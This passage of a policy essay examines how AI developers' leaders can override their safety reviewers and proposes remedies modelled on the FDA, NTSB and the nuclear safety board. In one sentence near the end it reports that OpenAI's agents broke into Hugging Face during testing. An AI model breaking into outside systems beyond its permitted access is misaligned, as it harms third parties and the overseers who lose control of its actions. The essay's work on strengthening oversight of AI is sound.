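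Liability is weaker still when the harm is very large. Like a company with a single drug, a developer cannot pay more than it has, and the disasters that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers could easily cost more than that. Lawsuits therefore deter ordinary harms better than they deter the disasters these reviewers look for.

Investors might sue as well. US securities law prohibits companies, public or private, from misleading investors about anything important. A developer that told investors its safety reviewers had supported a release, when they had opposed it, would be taking a serious legal risk. Publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, also have to describe their material risks in regular reports.

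But these rules don't generally require a developer to tell investors about every internal disagreement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main antifraud rule investors cannot sue over pure silence, only over an omission that makes a statement misleading. A developer that says little about its safety reviews therefore takes less legal risk than one that praises them. Investors also sue over their own losses, so shareholders have no claim if an override makes money and the harm falls on outsiders.

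### Beside a clinical hold and drug approval

The table applies each source of pressure to the release in the example. The last row shows how FDA could respond to a trial sponsor that refused advice to stop.

| Source of pressure | Who might learn of the override | Who could stop the release or trial | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 Act | The attorney general, most likely from an employee | Nobody under the Act | Up to $1 million per violation, but an override alone is probably not one |
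| EU AI Act | The AI Office, if OpenAI's report describes the dispute | The Commission, within the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Delaware and California conditions | The Safety and Security Committee, if someone tells it or it asks | The committee | A delayed or cancelled release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody before 1 January 2027 | Nobody, it appears | None before that date |
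| White House accord | An outside auditor with access to the advice | Nobody | Embarrassment |
| Unfair competition and nuisance law | A state attorney general, through an investigation | A judge | An injunction, lost profits and penalties |
| Clinical hold | FDA, from the sponsor, an ethics board or the committee | FDA | The trial stops until FDA is satisfied |

FDA can impose a hold because participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, even if the sponsor has followed all its own rules. California's Act instead requires a developer to keep its promises and describe the risk honestly. A developer with a permissive framework could release a very dangerous model and still comply with the Act, while a more cautious developer could violate it by missing a stricter target. The Act may therefore discourage developers from making specific promises, including a promise to follow their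 reviewers' advice.

The EU's power to restrict a model comes closer to a hold, and its fines are large enough to affect a developer's decision. In an invented example, overriding its reviewers is worth $300 million to a developer. It expects a 20% chance of paying $5 million in California and a 10% chance of a $1.5 billion fine in Europe. The expected cost is $151 million, so it releases the model. The European fine would deter it only if the chance of paying rose to about 20%.

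A new drug stays off the market until FDA approves it, even if the agency is slow. By contrast, an AI developer may publish its safety report on the day it releases the model, and the model stays available unless somebody acts against it. If OpenAI needed a regulator's approval to release the model in the example, its leadership could still reject the reviewers' advice, but the company could not earn the $300 million until the regulator approved the release.

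## Changes that could give AI reviewers more weight

If every AI model needed a regulator's approval, as every new drug does, the developer would no longer have the final say over a release. Smaller changes would leave the decision with the developer's leadership but make it harder to reject safety advice quietly or without consequences. These changes are a duty to respond to the reviewers, a temporary hold on release while a regulator examines a dispute, board approval for overriding the reviewers, heavier liability for unexplained overrides, and contracts that let outside assessors disagree publicly.

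### A duty to answer

If OpenAI's chief executive had a duty to answer the Safety Advisory Group, he could still release a model against its advice, but he would first have to give the group his reasons in writing. Two US safety boards have operated under this kind of rule for decades.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation addressed to the Secretary, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must give detailed reasons for refusing any part and a timetable for carrying out the rest. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. Each year the Secretary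 reports to Congress on the airline recommendations the department has refused or not yet carried out.

The NTSB then judges whether the response is good enough. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports that the agency closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, so recipients satisfied it in 90% of the closed cases. The *Safety Recommendations* page on the NTSB's website gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and nine, but nearly the same proportion.

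These rates make recipients look more compliant than they are, because the NTSB can leave a recommendation open for years after a poor response, hoping for a better one. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable. It closed only 43 recommendations to those agencies that year, 36 of them as acceptable.

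Other counts vary widely. An old AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives a long-run success rate of almost 82%. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations made to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. A journalism centre's analysis found that the rail regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

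One of the recommendations that the NTSB closed as unacceptable in 2025 had asked the FAA in 2019 to put all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards and to end an exception in the existing rules. The FAA replied that it had since required tour operators to have a safety management system, a formal procedure for finding and controlling hazards, and that it was writing guidance for its inspectors. It considered the recommendation dealt with. The NTSB answered that this requirement was no substitute for national standards and left the exception in place, but it closed the recommendation because the FAA planned to do nothing more.

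The FAA avoided openly refusing by claiming it had already done enough. It did the same when the NTSB recommended alerting FAA inspectors to the risks at airlines going through major upheavals, such as a merger or bankruptcy. The notice the FAA cited in reply predated the recommendation and did not emphasise the guidance the NTSB wanted inspectors to follow. A duty to answer can't prevent such replies, but it puts them on record beside the adviser's assessment.

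### What happens when the adviser can insist

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the US Department of Energy on safety at its nuclear weapons plants and related sites. The department both owns these sites and regulates them, so its position resembles that of an AI developer that writes its own safety framework. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out a longer exchange than the one for transport:

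1. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft, and he has 30 days to comment.
2. The board issues its final recommendation and publishes it for public comment.
3. The Secretary accepts or rejects it within 45 days of publication, though the board can give him up to 45 days more.
4. If he rejects any part, the board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. He publishes his reasons and sends them to committees of Congress.

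In June 2019 the board used this procedure to warn about the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board thought a violent accident there could expose many workers to doses high enough to cause radiation sickness or death. It asked for immediate protective measures, permanent controls and a review of the site's emergency response.

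The Department of Energy refused in September. Its *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* gives the department's argument that work already under way made further action "unnecessarily duplicative". In December the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) reaffirmed the recommendation and noted that the department had not disputed the board's technical analysis. The department refused again on 3 January 2020, saying that the high doses came from deliberately pessimistic calculations for choosing safety controls and were not what workers should expect.

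The exchange took almost seven months and left the decision unchanged. But the department had to defend its refusal twice, and Congress received its reasons. The department also agreed to evaluate the emergency measures that the board had questioned, so the board got a little of what it wanted, even though its recommendation would be listed as refused in a simple count.

Such refusals seem to be rare. According to *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), published by SRS Watch, a group that campaigns on the site, this was the first recommendation the department had rejected since Congress created the board in 1988. The department may have refused so rarely because the procedure makes refusal embarrassing, but the board may also have avoided recommendations that it expected the department to refuse.

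Acceptance doesn't guarantee quick action either. In June 2020 the Department of Energy accepted part of a recommendation on its nuclear safety rules. The board revised and reaffirmed the recommendation a year later, according to the department's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021). The resulting plan has 17 milestones, and the Department of Energy (2026) reports that in December 2024 and May 2025 it told the board of delays to three deliverables.

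### How often FDA departs from its advisers

FDA's record is a better measure of how often an authority follows advice. The agency consults committees of outside experts on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and they usually vote in public. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with FDA's eventual decisions. FDA followed the committee's advice in 262 cases and departed from it in 36 (12%). *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found a similar rate, with FDA's actions matching 75 of 88 recommendations (85%).

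FDA followed favourable votes on new drugs more often than unfavourable ones. It approved 142 of the 147 drugs that its advisory committees supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. Only some of those 20 approvals overruled the committee. Eight came within a year of the vote, and many of the later ones may have rested on new evidence.

Daval and colleagues caution that close agreement between FDA and its advisers has several possible explanations. The advisers may persuade FDA, they may predict what it already intends to do, or FDA may arrange the meeting to favour the answer it wants. FDA also asked for advice less often, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An authority that rarely rejects advice may have stopped asking for it when it expects to disagree.

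| Adviser | Recipient | Record | A refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard | In 2025, 36 recommendations closed as acceptable, 7 as unacceptable and 197 still open with unacceptable responses | National standards for air tours |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Secretary of Energy | No rejection before 2019, according to SRS Watch | Extra protection against a tritium accident |
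| FDA advisory committees | FDA | Action matched 262 of 298 votes | The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, approved despite a nearly unanimous vote against it |

None of these records shows how often the recipients would have followed the advice if they had not been required to respond to it. All three recipients are public bodies with no product to sell, so a company might refuse more often.

### A duty to answer inside an AI developer

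A developer could release a model long before a 90-day deadline expired, so its leadership should have to answer the reviewers before releasing the model or continuing a training run that the reviewers want to stop. The reviewers could then have a few days to reaffirm or revise their advice, as the nuclear board does. The leadership's final answer should also go to the directors, because they can reverse the decision.

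The procedure would take a few days and some of the chief executive's time. OpenAI has already explained, point by point, why it declined urgent suggestions for the gpt-oss models. California's 2025 Act imposes a small version of the duty by requiring developers to send monthly updates to employees who report a danger anonymously.

The nuclear board's statute lets the government withhold classified material from the public but still requires the Secretary to answer the board. Similarly, an AI developer could give its reviewers and directors its full reasons for rejecting safety advice and tell the public only that it had rejected the advice.

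Leadership could send a polite but empty reply, much as the FAA described its existing work as a solution. The reviewers could limit this by recording whether the reply addresses their evidence. A vague reply would then be a liability for the company in any later investigation. But the duty to reply adds no penalty by itself. In terms of the override rule, it mainly raises the chance that someone who can impose a penalty learns of the dispute.

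### A hold while a regulator examines the dispute

A regulator could have the power to pause a release or a training run when a developer's leadership wants to override its safety reviewers. The developer would notify the regulator and could go ahead if the regulator did nothing within, say, 30 days. US law already uses such waiting periods. A sponsor may generally start a trial of a new drug 30 days after FDA receives its application unless FDA imposes a hold, and companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days.

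The threat of a hold would change the developer's decision only if the hold were likely enough. Suppose an override is worth $300 million to the developer and has other expected costs of $100 million, and a hold would cost the developer $400 million. To deter the override, the expected cost of the hold must be at least the remaining $200 million, so its probability must be at least 0.5. The table, which also uses invented figures, splits that probability into the chance that the regulator hears of the override and the chance that it then acts.

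| Chance the regulator hears | Chance it then imposes a hold | Overall chance of a hold | Total expected cost ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 228 | Overrides |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 244 | Overrides |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 316 | Complies |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 300 | Just complies |

In the top row, a determined regulator does not deter the developer because the regulator will probably never hear of the dispute. Compulsory notice solves that problem, but it deters the developer only if the regulator is willing to act at least half the time.

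The length of the hold also matters. If a shorter hold cost the developer only $200 million, it would barely be a deterrent, even if it were sure to be imposed. A brief pause could still protect the public by giving the regulator time to examine the evidence before anyone can misuse the model.

Pausing an AI training run is easier to undo than stopping a clinical trial. The developer can save the partly trained model and continue later, whereas a stopped trial may never recover. The main drawbacks of a pause are delay and any computers left idle because the developer cannot use them for other work.

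Legislators have proposed stronger controls on releases than developers now face, though not this particular hold. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned unreasonably risky releases. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, became a target of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that would bar developers from deploying their most advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

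A regulator that can impose such a hold might do so too readily, because people would blame it for a disaster it allowed but seldom notice the benefits it delayed. Making holds end automatically reduces this danger. Allowing them only when the developer's own reviewers object also helps, since the regulator would then have a specific written concern to examine. The regulator should have to explain why that concern remains serious before it can extend a hold.

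### Board approval before an override

A developer could also require its board to approve any decision to reject its reviewers' advice. Routine releases would go ahead as they do now. In the invented example given earlier, this requirement more than doubled the board's chance of preventing a wrongly approved release.

The nuclear board's statute similarly sends the most serious decisions to a higher official. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, its recommendation also goes to the President, who decides whether to accept it. The Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the facility, can then only advise the President.

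The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 shows why the final decision-maker needs to receive the reviewers' own words. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in cold weather, but their managers reversed the recommendation the night before the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. Requiring a second approval adds little protection if the people whose judgement is in question control what the second decision-maker hears.

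The commentary on OpenAI's first framework went further and proposed a veto for every body in the process. By contrast, under OpenAI's published rules, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations no longer go to the board. But if the board's Safety and Security Committee already has the approval right that Not For Private Gain describes, OpenAI could make this change largely by publishing the committee's terms and sending it the group's advice.

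Directors might still approve every override without much scrutiny, and the chief executive could then share the blame with them. Letting the reviewers present their case without management in the room would help, as would a small technical staff that works only for the directors. These arrangements would cost money and perhaps add a week to each dispute, which is little compared with what training a leading model requires.

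The approval requirement would also need protection from OpenAI's leadership, which decides on amendments to the framework and could remove the requirement if it found it inconvenient. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could make the requirement harder to remove by including it in any future conditions they negotiate with the company.

### Heavier liability for an unexplained override

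Courts already treat a rejected warning as evidence that a company knew of a danger. A legislature could also increase the damages or penalties for a developer that rejected its reviewers' written advice without recording adequate reasons. A developer that did record adequate reasons would face the ordinary rules, even if its decision turned out to be wrong.

Criminal law offers a precedent for setting a company's penalty by how it made its decisions as well as by how much harm it did. The US sentencing guidelines raise a convicted company's fine if senior managers took part in the offence or tolerated it, and can lower the fine if the company had an effective compliance programme.

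Suppose the $100 million in other expected costs comes from a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in court. If an unexplained override doubled the damages, the expected cost would rise to $200 million, and a 0.25 probability of a hold would be enough to deter the developer. The regulator could be much less willing to impose a hold and still have the same effect.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would let people sue under federal law over harm from defective AI products. Such a law would make a reviewer's warning more valuable as evidence, even without a special rule for overriding reviewers.

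Requiring developers to carry liability insurance could make them pay for overriding safety advice sooner than a lawsuit would. An insurer could ask how often leadership had rejected such advice and charge more if it found no good reasons. If an unexplained override led to harm, the insurer should still pay the victims, who might otherwise receive nothing, and then recover the money from the developer. Insurers have few past claims from which to price a rare disaster, so their premiums could be badly wrong at first.

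A developer that fears heavier damages has a reason to keep safety advice out of writing. Penalising developers only when they override advice without explaining why weakens that incentive, but the law would also have to treat a missing review as a failure. Otherwise a company could escape the penalty by never asking its reviewers for a recommendation. Even then, liability would do little about disasters that cost more than the developer and its insurer can pay.

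### Letting outside assessors dissent or resign

External assessors could have a contractual right to state publicly that they disagree with a developer's decision, or to resign and explain why. Auditors of publicly traded companies in the United States have something close to this. When an auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose recent disagreements about its accounts. It must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether the announcement is accurate, and publish the letter, so investors get the auditor's account of the departure as well as the company's.

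Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish unfavourable findings. A stronger contract would let any assessor publish a short dissent within a few days of a release. The developer could ask the assessor to remove secrets and dangerous technical details, but not the fact of the dissent or the general reason for it. A neutral expert could settle disputes over redactions, much like the mediator that Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets suggest for clinical trials.

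Paying the assessor in advance would mean it loses less money if it resigns. The contract should also give the assessor the internal reviewers' recommendation and leadership's response. Otherwise, it might not learn that leadership had overridden the reviewers, and it could base an objection only on the test results it saw.

A standard contract would help settle the dispute between OpenAI and critics such as Sydney Von Arx over how much access assessors should have. It would also stop developers from choosing whichever assessor accepts the weakest rights.

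Public dissent can mislead people even when it is justified, as happened with the complaint about AstraZeneca's vaccine figures. An assessor who resigns loses the access needed to check whether the developer fixes the problem, so publishing a dissent while continuing the work will often be more useful. Resignation makes sense when the developer prevents the assessor from doing the job or misrepresents the assessor's findings.

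### Objections to giving reviewers more power

Clinical trials have agreed stopping rules, while AI reviewers have few. For example, there is no agreement on how often testers must defeat a model's safeguards before the model counts as too dangerous to release. This is a good reason not to give reviewers an automatic veto, but a weaker reason to let leadership ignore them, because leadership's duty to answer reviewers matters most where reasonable people can disagree. At Savannah River, a formal analysis did not settle the dispute, since the two sides disagreed about what its worst-case doses meant.

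Reviewers could make their judgements more predictable by setting their criteria before testing begins. They could say, for example, that they will recommend restricted access if testers obtain usable weapons instructions in more than two of 100 attempts. The number would be partly arbitrary, like the stopping thresholds in the CAIRO6 cancer trial, but leadership could no longer say that the reviewers invented the standard after seeing the result.

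A regulator may not understand the evidence well enough to settle a dispute, because developers can pay experts more than a government can and their staff know the model better. This is a serious objection to letting a regulator impose a hold, and a country without a competent technical agency should probably build one first. The objection mostly doesn't apply to changes that need no regulator, such as a duty to answer or board approval. A regulator that hears only disputes would also have a narrower task than one that examines every model, and it would start with two written positions from people who know the system.

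Delay could help a rival, possibly a less careful one. A month can matter when several companies are about to release similar models, and holding back a model prevents less harm if a comparable one is already publicly available. The regulator should consider both points when deciding whether to extend a hold. Applying the rule to every developer that sells in the country would reduce the disadvantage, including against foreign companies, but it would not help against a rival that develops models for its own government or never sells there. Notifying the board and requiring a written answer take so little time that competition is a poor argument against them.

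A rule that covered only releases would miss some of the most dangerous moments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release to hold. Developers may use a powerful model internally for months before they sell it, or never sell it. The changes should therefore also cover internal use and further training once a model reaches a high level of danger. That would mean more disputes and more monitoring inside the company, but OpenAI already requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level.

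The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may soften their advice when it can lead to penalties for their employer. Suppose reviewers currently object to ten releases and leadership heeds four objections. After the change, they object to only six releases and leadership heeds five objections. The share of advice that leadership follows rises from 40% to 83%, but only one more release is made safer, and four concerns no longer appear in the record.

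The nuclear board's procedure creates an opportunity for such softening. Since 2013 the board has had to send the Secretary a draft before it issues a recommendation. The Secretary may correct mistakes, but may also persuade the board to ask for less. An AI developer could keep the reviewers' first draft so that directors could see what changed after leadership commented. It could also have each reviewer separately record an estimate of the danger before the group discusses what to recommend. The group might still settle on mild advice, but the directors would know how worried its members had been.

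If reviewers gained more influence, leadership could respond by consulting them less. FDA has been holding fewer advisory meetings, which shows that an authority can follow most of the advice it receives while asking for less of it. The rules would therefore have to specify which decisions need a review, and reviewers would need the right to examine a model without waiting for leadership to ask.
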